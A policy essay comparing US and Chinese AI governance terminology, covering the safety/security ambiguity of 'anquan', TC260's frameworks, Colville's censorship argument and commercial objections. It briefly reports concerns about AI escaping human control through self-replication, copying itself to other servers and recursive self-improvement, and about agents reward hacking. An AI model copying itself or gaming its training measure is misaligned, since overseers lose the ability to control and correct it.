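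The row on weapons knowledge could also mislead readers, because Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" for dangerous knowledge that reaches people who would misuse it. This is probably why Li's definition covers terrorists. An American who searched Framework 2.0 for "loss of control" would find two different hazards and might count both as agreement. Someone who believes in convergence can answer that both hazards are on both countries' lists, and that negotiators can discuss hazards without agreeing on the headings. That seems right as long as the negotiators spell out each hazard and don't rely on the phrase.

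The two countries may even be close on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a threshold that includes damage of at least billions of dollars. The paper finds this threshold consistent with both the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief and "catastrophic risk" in California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI. The Chinese plan wasn't written with AI in mind, so the match is partly coincidence, but it would give negotiators a number to start from.

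### The Action Plan says little about extreme risks

China's Action Plan of July 2025 is weaker evidence for convergence. Only the tenth of its 13 points is devoted to safety governance. That point calls for risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, an AI testing system, shared information about threats, and emergency response. It also calls for better data protection and ways to trace AI services to prevent abuse. Nearly all of these measures were already in Framework 1.0. But the tenth point does not mention weapons or loss of control, the hazards that make the frameworks interesting to Americans.

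Development takes up much more of the text than safety does. One point covers safety, while six promote innovation, the use of AI in industry, digital infrastructure, an open ecosystem for developers, the supply of data, and adoption by public agencies. The twelfth point covers capacity building, which means helping developing countries get the equipment, training and skills to use AI.

The intended readers explain a lot of this. The plan addresses foreign governments, many of which fear missing out on AI more than losing control of it, and it supports China's bid to lead on AI governance. The experts at the Shanghai conference where Beijing announced the plan were less restrained. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned there that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported.

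Americans who read only what Beijing writes for foreigners will underestimate the convergence. The better evidence is in technical documents that China writes mainly for domestic readers. Because of that audience, the language is more likely to be sincere, but American diplomats are less likely to have seen it.

### The objection from binding standards

A skeptic can accept all of this and still say it proves little, because frameworks are not law. On this view, the standards that Chinese companies must meet are a better guide to the Chinese government's concerns, and those standards have dealt mostly with content and with harms that AI already causes.

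The evidence for this objection is good. In April 2025, China released the final versions of three national standards on the security of generative AI. AI Safety in China reports that they cover 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. One of the standards requires companies to fine-tune their models on at least 200 examples for each risk. The standards are formally "recommended", but companies have to submit documents based on them when they register a service. The final text also omits the passage on long-term risks that TC260 had dropped from the draft.

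One week after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, with four levels of severity. The highest level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks, but AI Safety in China found nothing in them about loss of control. A company following them would therefore have to improvise if its model began copying itself to other servers.

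*AI Safety in China* reports that a major think tank with ties to the state acknowledged that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the scenario unlikely to happen soon.

Sheehan and Singer base their prediction that the frameworks will soon become binding rules partly on standards for labeling AI-generated content, some of which took effect within a year of Framework 1.0. But Beijing already cared most about controlling content, so this precedent is weak evidence that the passages on loss of control will become rules as well.

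A better reply is that the objection holds China to a standard that the United States doesn't meet either. NIST's framework is voluntary, and Biden's executive order has been revoked. The two countries' lists of extreme risks can be compared even if neither has the force of law. The objection refutes the claim that China regulates extreme risks, but the convergence claim is about which hazards officials can name, and a framework may be enough for that. A Chinese official who wants to discuss self-replicating AI with Americans can point to a text prepared under the CAC's guidance, without having to defend the idea as a foreign import.

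The objection still lowers what Americans should expect from a shared term. If Chinese regulators rank loss of control well below harmful content, they may readily agree to the words in a joint text and then assign very few people to work on the problem.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese officials have since begun to describe loss of control as a more immediate problem. Framework 1.0 placed uncontrollable AI "in the future", and Framework 2.0 warned that a sudden leap in intelligence could not be ruled out. In the preface to Framework 3.0, from September 2026, TC260 wrote that AI has already begun to accelerate its own development, with models optimizing themselves and recursively improving, and called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. An expert had made much the same point at the Shanghai conference fourteen months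 earlier, but Framework 3.0 was written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

The new framework also has a roughly nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the interview that 华侨网 published, Wen Yuheng explained that models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions can now affect the physical world. TC260 adds in the preface that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger and smarter, and may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, an assessment that American security officials could endorse as written.

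Other Chinese institutions have moved in the same direction. A few days before Framework 3.0 came out, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models separates misuse from loss of control, as most American researchers do. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. By October the newsletter was covering "reward hacking", a typical American safety topic, in which AI agents game the measure they are trained to maximize. It described how DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tries to stop its agents from doing this.

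The legal position has changed less. Framework 3.0 is still only guidance, and Xinhua reported that the new edition keeps the same basic structure of classified risks, technical responses and broader governance. TC260 still calls promoting innovation the first priority. Chinese experts published new draft AI laws in the autumn, but none of their drafts from earlier years became law.

Researchers in both countries use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities, and warnings about self-improving AI are largely about how such AI might arise. But the White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", so a Chinese official who warns about superintelligence in the researchers' sense may have to explain to an American counterpart that the warning is not about AI in general.

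## The case that the same words hide different meanings

Few American officials read Chinese, so most know China's AI policy from translations. The word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators have to choose between them. Skeptics of the convergence case argue that some of the apparent agreement comes from this choice. An American who reads "AI safety" in a Chinese document may think of a model that deceives its developers, while the regulator who wrote *anquan* may have meant both that and a chatbot that contradicts the government's position on Taiwan.

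The argument doesn't require bad faith. Every translation can be defensible, and both governments can sincerely believe they have agreed, until one sends the other its test results and they discover they meant different things.

### How Chinese speakers tell the meanings apart

Chinese speakers can distinguish safety from security, usually by putting another word in front of *anquan*. *Guojia anquan* (国家安全) is national security, and *wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is cybersecurity. Engineers use *gongneng anquan* (功能安全), "functional safety", to mean keeping systems such as a car's electronics from hurting people when something fails. China Daily's vocabulary column *每日一词* (2025) repeats a familiar slogan that uses *anquan* twice and is still easy to translate: "without cybersecurity there is no national security".

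"AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) is a newer compound, and its meaning has not settled. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government think tank that tests models for hazardous content, compares it with the older compounds for cybersecurity and data security in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* governance. CAICT finds that AI *anquan* involves more varied risks, less mature defenses and harder testing. But readers still can't tell from the compound alone whether a writer means accidents, attacks or both.

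Readers can often tell what "safety" means from the surrounding text. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leaders issued a major plan for economic and social policy, and its official English version calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, offers a more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan to regulate. Sheehan notes that the clause appears in a passage on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while AI-generated content is in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, so "safety" is a fair translation.

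For years, party leaders used a stock phrase about making AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and control by the Chinese state. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that violated people's rights. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't settle which meaning is intended. This acknowledges the ambiguity, but a diplomat can't easily do the same in a speech.

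### One title and one sentence, translated twice

In September 2024, TC260 published a framework titled 人工智能安全治理框架, which is word for word "artificial intelligence", "*anquan*", "governance", "framework". TC260's own English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework", and an American reader will probably group it with NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. If TC260 had written "AI Security Governance Framework", the same reader might have expected a text about hackers and stolen models, or about threats to the Chinese state, and passed it to a different office.

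The framework's first numbered principle contains a good sentence for the same experiment. In the official English, TC260 promises to "make every effort to ensure AI safety" and to act promptly against several kinds of risk. Here is the sentence in simpler words, with each translation of *anquan*:

- *We will do all we can to make AI safe, and act quickly against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights.*
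- *We will do all we can to make AI secure, and act quickly against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights.*

Both versions describe the same policy. In the first, the government seems to be promising a well-made product, and national security is one of three things that a badly made one might damage. An American agency could have written that sentence. In the second, "secure" leads the reader to expect "national security", so the government seems to be claiming the power to step in whenever AI threatens the state, and the public interest and individual rights look like additions.

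When a Chinese sentence uses *anquan* for AI and *guojia anquan* for "national security", a Chinese reader sees one idea throughout. Translating the first *anquan* as "safety" divides that idea into an engineering goal and a political one.

TC260's translators also switched between "safety" and "security". The framework's opening commitments include a "vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", followed by "equal emphasis on development and security". Both phrases come from China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which uses *anquan* in each. The English version from China's Ministry of Commerce also uses "security". The four adjectives belong to Chinese foreign policy. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, use them to explain China's whole approach to AI *anquan* as an application of Beijing's Global Security Initiative,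 a program about relations between states. "Cooperative safety" would be an odd translation in that context, but "equal emphasis on development and safety" would sound natural, and much like the American argument over innovation and regulation.

Another sentence in the framework needs both "safety" and "security" in English. TC260 warns that false or harmful AI content can threaten "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". This sentence appears under a heading about "content safety".

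### Official and independent translators disagree

The mix of "safety" and "security" in English-language Chinese sources looks more like inconsistent translation than a plan to mislead anyone. If Beijing had chosen "safety" to reassure foreigners, state media would presumably have used it from the start. But the day after the framework came out, the Chinese government's English website carried Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), which said the framework would help create a "safe, reliable" setting for AI research. A day later, *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024), in China Daily, used "secure, reliable" instead. By September 2025 the newspaper was using "safety" for Framework 2.0.

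Independent translators also disagree about how to translate *anquan*. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, used "security" for a CAICT white paper on AI *anquan*. *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) shows how broadly CAICT used the word. "Algorithmic security risks" include opaque algorithms and defective models, which American engineers would usually call safety problems. "Societal security risks" include structural unemployment, and "national security risks" include threats to the "political system".

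CAICT also counted uses of AI *for* security as part of AI *anquan*, and its examples include censoring online content and monitoring public opinion. An American reader would be surprised to find the white paper recommending AI for censorship if its title said "AI Safety", or discussing unemployment if its title said "AI Security".

CSET's translators chose "safety" for the title of a later document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), although a cybersecurity committee, TC260, wrote it and the tests it describes include political control of what a model says. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes in a footnote that CSET's title differs slightly from the official English one. The number of Chinese documents with "AI safety" in their English titles therefore depends partly on translators' choices.

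Different words can also hide agreement. In 2021, Chinese scientists published a paper warning that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe. Its English title was "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", so an American searching for Chinese work on "AI safety" could easily miss it, though few Chinese papers come closer to the concerns of American safety researchers.

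Western governments produce the same confusion in the other direction. British and American cyber agencies, with partners in more than a dozen other countries, issued guidelines for developing secure AI systems. The Chinese version from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is titled *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), which translates "secure AI" as *anquan* AI. A Chinese reader could reasonably translate the title back into English as "guidelines for developing safe AI systems" and conclude that the FBI had endorsed a text on AI safety.

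### The China Media Project's argument

Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, argued in July 2025 that the two countries have different hazards in mind. If so, better translation would not solve all of these problems. Colville was responding to Western researchers and AI developers, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

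Colville's main example is a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, and the English text says "AI safety and security". The companies promised to test their models, partly by "red-teaming", which means asking a model difficult or hostile questions to see whether it misbehaves. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards.

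Colville interpreted these promises using the national standards on generative AI that China finalized a few months later, which the signatories must have known were coming. The standards require companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover the standards' 31 risks, which are listed under the heading 主要安全风险, or "main *anquan* risks". The first group of risks, on socialist values, includes "undermining national unity and social stability".

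According to sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped write, a model should treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratization as a danger to national unity, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. Colville also found that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards, so they probably understood *anquan* in this sense when they signed.

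Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some programs but also praised the government. Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, which suggests that its answer came from its training rather than a filter on the company's website.

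There is good evidence of what a Chinese company must do to launch a product, but weaker evidence of what the companies meant by the pledge, because a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about losing control of it. The pledge's later history suggests that they may do both. In July 2025, CAICT and several partners published an expanded version that added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2025) reported. Its Chinese title uses *anquan* once where the English title has "Security and Safety". Sheehan's reading of the party's 2024 plan also raises doubt, since the party discussed AI *anquan* and AI content in separate places.

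Colville establishes that an American learns very little from a sentence such as "our model passed its *anquan* tests". The tests may have covered biological weapons, Taiwan, or both. The institution that wrote the tests is a better clue to their content than the word *anquan*. The CAC is also the censorship office, so *anquan* probably includes political content in any text it supervises. That includes TC260's frameworks. Even Sheehan and Singer, who take Framework 2.0's passages on extreme risk seriously, call the party's focus on information content "unwavering".

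### Which words appear near "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure the difference instead of arguing from examples. They collected official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program split each text into terms, treating fixed phrases such as "high risk" as single terms. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms helped the program find where each Chinese word ended.

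The program then moved a window of 15 terms along each text, one term at a time, and recorded which words appeared in the same window. Guo and Zhang scored each pair by comparing how often the two words appeared together with how often they would have done so by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

NPMI = PMI / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the first word, P(y) the share that contain the second, and P(x, y) the share that contain both. PMI is pointwise mutual information, which the second line normalizes to a score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means that the two words share a window as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they appear only together.

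| Texts | Words near "safety" or *anquan* | Score | Approximate mentions of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Robustness | 0.38 | 1 |
| US | Reliability | 0.34 | 1 |
| US | Harm | 0.18 | 72 |
| EU | Health | 0.52 | 83 |
| EU | Security | 0.32 | 93 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 9 |
| China | Testing | 0.23 | 7 |
| China | Filing (registering a model with the authorities) | 0.20 | 3 |
| China | Society | 0.19 | 43 |

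Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their view, American officials treat AI safety as an engineering quality, European officials as product safety, and Chinese officials as the maintenance of social order. Guo and Zhang call this difference "structural incommensurability" and doubt that technical adjustments can overcome it.

The last column is a reason to be careful. A word that appears once falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows of the American texts. So the finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering quality depends on one mention of each word, possibly in the same sentence. The measure gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near "safety". "Safety" is in 280 American windows, roughly one in seven, so by chance it would be in about two of the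 15 windows that contain "robustness", but it is in 14. "Harm" appears near "safety" in many more places but scores lower because it also appears in many places where "safety" doesn't.

The Chinese evidence is a little stronger, with "stability" appearing about nine times. Guo and Zhang read 稳定 (*wending*, "stability") as social stability, but Chinese writers also use the word for machines. Gui Changni (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance and Development Trend Research*, lists stability with interpretability and transparency as qualities that an AI system needs. A count of neighboring words can't show whether a regulator meant social or technical stability. "Testing", the second word on the Chinese list, fits an engineering concern at least as well as it fits censorship.

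The scores are also hard to compare across countries. *Anquan* appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, so no word can appear near it much more often than chance would predict. The windows may also be wider than they sound. The American scores imply only about 2,000 windows, far fewer than the number of words in Biden's order alone. The program apparently counted only selected terms, so a window of 15 could span several sentences.

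The results of Guo and Zhang's study depend most on the choice of documents. "Automated system" appears 209 times in the American texts and "safety" only 26 times, which suggests that documents about civil rights and automated decisions make up much of the collection. Including Pentagon directives would have changed which words appear near "safety", and including America's AI Action Plan might have too. In the Chinese texts, words such as "label" and "add" are prominent, probably because of rules that require companies to label AI-generated content. The study supports the claim that these particular texts use "safety" differently, but it doesn't show that the two governments are unable to discuss the same hazard.

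### A proposal for a separate Chinese word

Some Chinese engineers find the ambiguity of *anquan* a nuisance in their own work. Zhao Xingyu, who teaches cybersecurity at Wuhan University, proposes a separate Chinese term for "security" in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, published in Chinese and English in May 2026. The term would be *anbao* (安保), or *anbaoxing* (安保性) for a property of a system, and *anquan* would then mean mainly "safety".

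Zhao borrows a simple test from Bloomfield and Rushby, two researchers on critical systems. Safety is about harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security is about harm that the surroundings do to the system. Engineers need both words because one kind of harm can lead to the other. The slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" makes sense in English, but both words are usually translated into Chinese as *anquan*, so it becomes "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*".

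Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer claims to have dealt with every known hazard. An attacker gets around the check on software updates and changes how the car's sensors interpret the road. This security failure invalidates the developer's safety claim. But if reviewers see only an "*anquan* problem" in the review documents, they may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the company protects its updates.

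Zhao also considered *anfang* (安防), which makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and *baomixing* (保密性), which covers only confidentiality. *Anbao* already means protection against hostile acts in some official settings, such as a security arrangement between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police.

The proposal would not change existing laws and standards. Authors would keep the official names of those laws and standards, add the new term in a note, and put the English word in brackets after *anquanxing* (安全性, "safety") or *anbaoxing* at first use. Zhao hopes the habit will spread through papers, textbooks and course outlines, and accepts that the new term will fall out of use if it proves useless.

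The proposal has a fair chance in engineering papers that cover both subjects, where the present wording causes real trouble. Its chances in policy look poor, because *anquan* is in the titles of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and Zhao calls established usage the strongest objection to the idea. Four months after the proposal, TC260 still used *anquan* for both meanings on the cover of Framework 3.0. Zhao also concedes that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, though the same was once true of "firewall".

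Colville's worry would probably remain even if officials adopted the new Chinese word. By Zhao's test, a chatbot that makes a statement the party considers subversive harms its surroundings, so the offense would still fall under *anquan*, now officially translated as "safety". Zhao's bracketed English words may be more useful to diplomats than the new Chinese one, because diplomats can start using them without anyone's permission.

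### English is ambiguous too

One reply to the skeptics is that English speakers mix up "safety" and "security" even though they have a separate word for each. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes researchers and policymakers using the terms interchangeably or inconsistently. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey backed by many governments, counts preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" as safety, although deliberate misuse would normally be a matter of security. In the British and American guidelines, "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attackers, but it can also mean protecting a country from people who use AI.

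In November 2023 the British government founded an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* connects the new name with a wider tendency to see technology as national power, and mentions that Chinese has only one word for both safety and security. Tsinghua CISS's Chinese term for an AI safety institute, 人工智能安全研究所, could equally mean an AI security institute, so a Chinese newspaper would have to print the English names to explain what the British had changed.

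An American and a British official could also misunderstand each other about "AI safety", yet they manage to work together. This answers the claim that ambiguity makes cooperation impossible. It is a weaker answer to Colville, because "safety" and "security" in English overlap mostly on accidents, misuse and attacks, and neither word normally covers criticism of the government.

A broad word also helps in diplomacy because each government can sign a text without giving up its own meaning. This is enough when the text only expresses concern, like the declaration both countries signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which placed no new requirements on them. It causes problems when the text requires someone to act. If the two governments promised to exchange the results of "AI safety tests", a Chinese company could hand over its model's answers to 2,000 questions about socialist values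 and national unity, an American company could hand over results from tests of whether its model helps people make pathogens, and both would have kept the promise. A promise to exchange "tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon" would be equally clear in both languages, without the governments first having to agree on what *anquan* means.

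## The case that safety wording favors one side

An official may understand a safety promise and still refuse to sign it. If two governments agree to exchange "tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon", someone has to choose the tests, and one side may learn more from the results than the other. Skeptics in both countries conclude that no safety phrase is neutral, even when it is translated well.

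In June 2026, U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this risk above safety and job losses, and said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead".

No joint text can cover that risk, since China won't promise to stay behind. Bessent's explanation also makes agreeing to talks look like an admission of weakness. His explanation may be partly right, because concern grew in both countries after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. But a Chinese official could want talks simply because such a model is dangerous, whoever built it.

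### Washington's objection to "global governance"

The fullest official argument comes from Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios complained that international forums keep up "a general atmosphere of fear", which becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and centralized control, and that people who act "in the name of safety" thereby make it more likely that governments will use AI for tyranny. Kratsios also argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and cited nuclear power as a warning, saying the world had left it undeveloped for decades.

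Kratsios told the UN in 2025 that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He was more careful after the September 2026 summit, writing that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

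That leaves room for an agreement between two governments about a particular hazard. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, drew a similar distinction in June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he described the White House as "highly skeptical" of letting international bodies govern AI, but said the administration was open to working with other countries on some security threats. He was talking mainly about allies, so this is only weak evidence of what Washington would accept from Beijing.

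China's foreign ministry sees no such danger in global governance. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked on September 28 whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, and he said China wanted the UN to remain "the main channel", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios would probably strike out a sentence saying that the dialogue "contributes to global AI governance", which Guo would find routine.

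### What the renamed institute has to do

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", an odd charge against an institute named for safety. Although Lutnick distrusted what earlier officials had done with "security", he kept the word, promising that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

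Americans disagree about how much the institute's renaming changed. Carvao (2025) argued that "language is never neutral" in governing AI, and that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name.

The center's task list includes both safety testing and competition with other countries. Its staff still evaluate models under voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But they must also look for backdoors in "adversary" AI systems, resist foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". So a Chinese laboratory that compared biosecurity tests with the center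 would be working with an agency that also investigates Chinese models and promotes American standards over others.

Seven weeks later the White House combined the same aims in America's AI Action Plan (2025). One section is titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration lists the UN, the G7, the G20 and other bodies there, and objects to burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The next section covers stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips.

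The plan's description of the hazard also assumes that America is ahead. Because of that lead, it says, the dangers in American frontier models are likely to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is a reasonable argument for testing American models first, but a Chinese official who accepted the statement would also be accepting that China is behind and is an adversary. The plan even uses "alignment" in a way that favors one side, directing the center to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

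### How shared words could cost American companies

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a more detailed commercial argument in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They begin with what Chinese rules require. Under one TC260 document, a developer must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

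Wong and Fedasiuk think such rules can spread through standards bodies, regional agreements and infrastructure sales. In 2025, Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organizations, many related to AI and the internet. That September, China and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN agreed to launch an "AI safety network", along with a plan to promote AI adoption. A ministry that already buys Chinese data centers and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it easiest to copy Chinese rules too.

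American companies would then have three bad choices in that country. They could build a special version of the model, leave the market to Chinese competitors, or comply and suppress questions that Beijing dislikes. Chinese companies would already comply. Google had a similar problem in China itself, where it opened a self-censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

A shared phrase could make it easier for other countries to adopt Chinese AI rules. If Washington endorsed "content safety" in a joint text, a ministry in a third country could cite the American signature when it adopted the rules on training data from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee.

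The argument is weakest on whether other countries will copy the political parts of China's rules. Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, which shows that Chinese standards spread abroad, but not that the censorship rules spread with them. They also point to features that Apple delayed in Europe because of the EU's Digital Markets Act. That is a competition law, so the example shows that regulation can delay products but is weak evidence about safety wording. Wong and Fedasiuk still want the United States to join international forums and help write the rules. Kratsios has a similar worry about who controls the rules but concludes that there should be no global ones.

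### When safety research helps a rival

A phrase can also favor one side through the technology it covers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful. Developers can use human ratings to train a model toward freedom and equality, or toward party ideology. They can use a test of whether a model can attack computer networks to train a model to attack them. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which help most where chips are scarce.

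During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent unauthorized nuclear launches. It was warier of sharing such technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, an army that trusts its AI more may use it in more dangerous places.

RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same things, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. It therefore prefers to discuss risk management and incident reporting. Americans might even learn something about reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required it in some form. Someone who proposes "technical safety cooperation" is therefore asking for more than the phrase suggests, while someone who proposes "incident reporting" is asking for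 less.

### Why Chinese experts suspect containment

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same month Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Beijing used it to claim that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and to oppose "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. TC260 wrote Framework 1.0 to implement the initiative and repeated the complaint in the framework's list of supply-chain risks. But the committee also told Chinese companies that offer models abroad to comply with export controls, so it objects to American controls rather than to export controls in general.

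Besides official grievances, Chinese suspicion has another source, which is that some of the Americans who warn most about AI also want China to have fewer chips. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that on May 14, 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper on two possible futures for AI leadership. The company warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to come within a few months of American models. According to *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical post in the ChinAI newsletter, the United States has a commanding lead in one future, while in the other China stays neck and neck and the result is "authoritarian AI leadership". Anthropic recommended doing more to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories.

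Anthropic has also proposed that leading laboratories in several countries might pause together, with verification. A second Fudan University analysis explains that the pause would need both American and Chinese participation, then discusses the proposal as part of the company's "long-term positioning" and its "AI safety narrative".

The two proposals are consistent if a large American lead makes a safe outcome more likely. A Chinese official who doesn't believe that would see Anthropic as asking China to give up chips now and possibly to stop training later, when it would be further behind.

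Kratsios and Dong Ting of Tsinghua disagree about nearly everything else, but both suspect that the largest AI companies gain from describing their products as dangerous. Kratsios says that safety talk "entrenches incumbents", while Dong complains that talk of existential risk makes American companies indispensable.

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian (2026) makes a milder version of the Chinese argument. Xiao objects that Americans increasingly justify export controls, investment limits and technology alliances on national security grounds, and asks them not to view all AI governance through "technological containment". But Xiao considers AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse too dangerous for either country to manage alone, and evidently still finds the word "safety" usable, since it appears in the title.

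People's motives for warning about a hazard are weak evidence about whether it exists, and TC260 lists loss of control among its own concerns. The Chinese objection is more convincing when it is about who decides. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, insisted that a limit on AI "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties". It also accused Anthropic's Claude of covert monitoring, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. This accusation is much like the American center's search for backdoors in Chinese models. Each side can use the language of safety to make the other's products look untrustworthy.

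### Xi's security doctrine in a technical text

Some phrases, such as "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in Framework 1.0, commit a signatory to a view of world politics. Xi promoted this concept at a security conference in Shanghai in 2014 and made it the first commitment of the Global Security Initiative in 2022.

Xi explained each adjective in 2014. Security is "common" when it protects every country, "comprehensive" when it covers newer threats as well as military ones, "cooperative" when countries pursue it through dialogue, and "sustainable" when they attend to both development and security. Xi added that strengthening an alliance aimed at a third party doesn't help common security. In 2022 he included the "wanton use" of unilateral sanctions among the things to oppose.

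An American negotiator could accept the four adjectives in their ordinary English sense. A Chinese diplomat could later cite the American signature as support for Xi's doctrine, then argue that chip controls coordinated with American allies violate it. TC260 probably didn't include the phrase for that purpose, since Chinese agencies routinely repeat the leadership's language. But the phrase would still cause trouble in a joint text, and it could be removed without losing any content about AI hazards.

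The phrase "equal emphasis on development and security" is harder to judge. It sounds familiar to Americans, but in Chinese policy it also implies that holding back a country's development makes that country less secure. TC260 states this explicitly when it promises to protect "national sovereignty, security and development interests". Under that wording, a chip shortage can count as a security problem.

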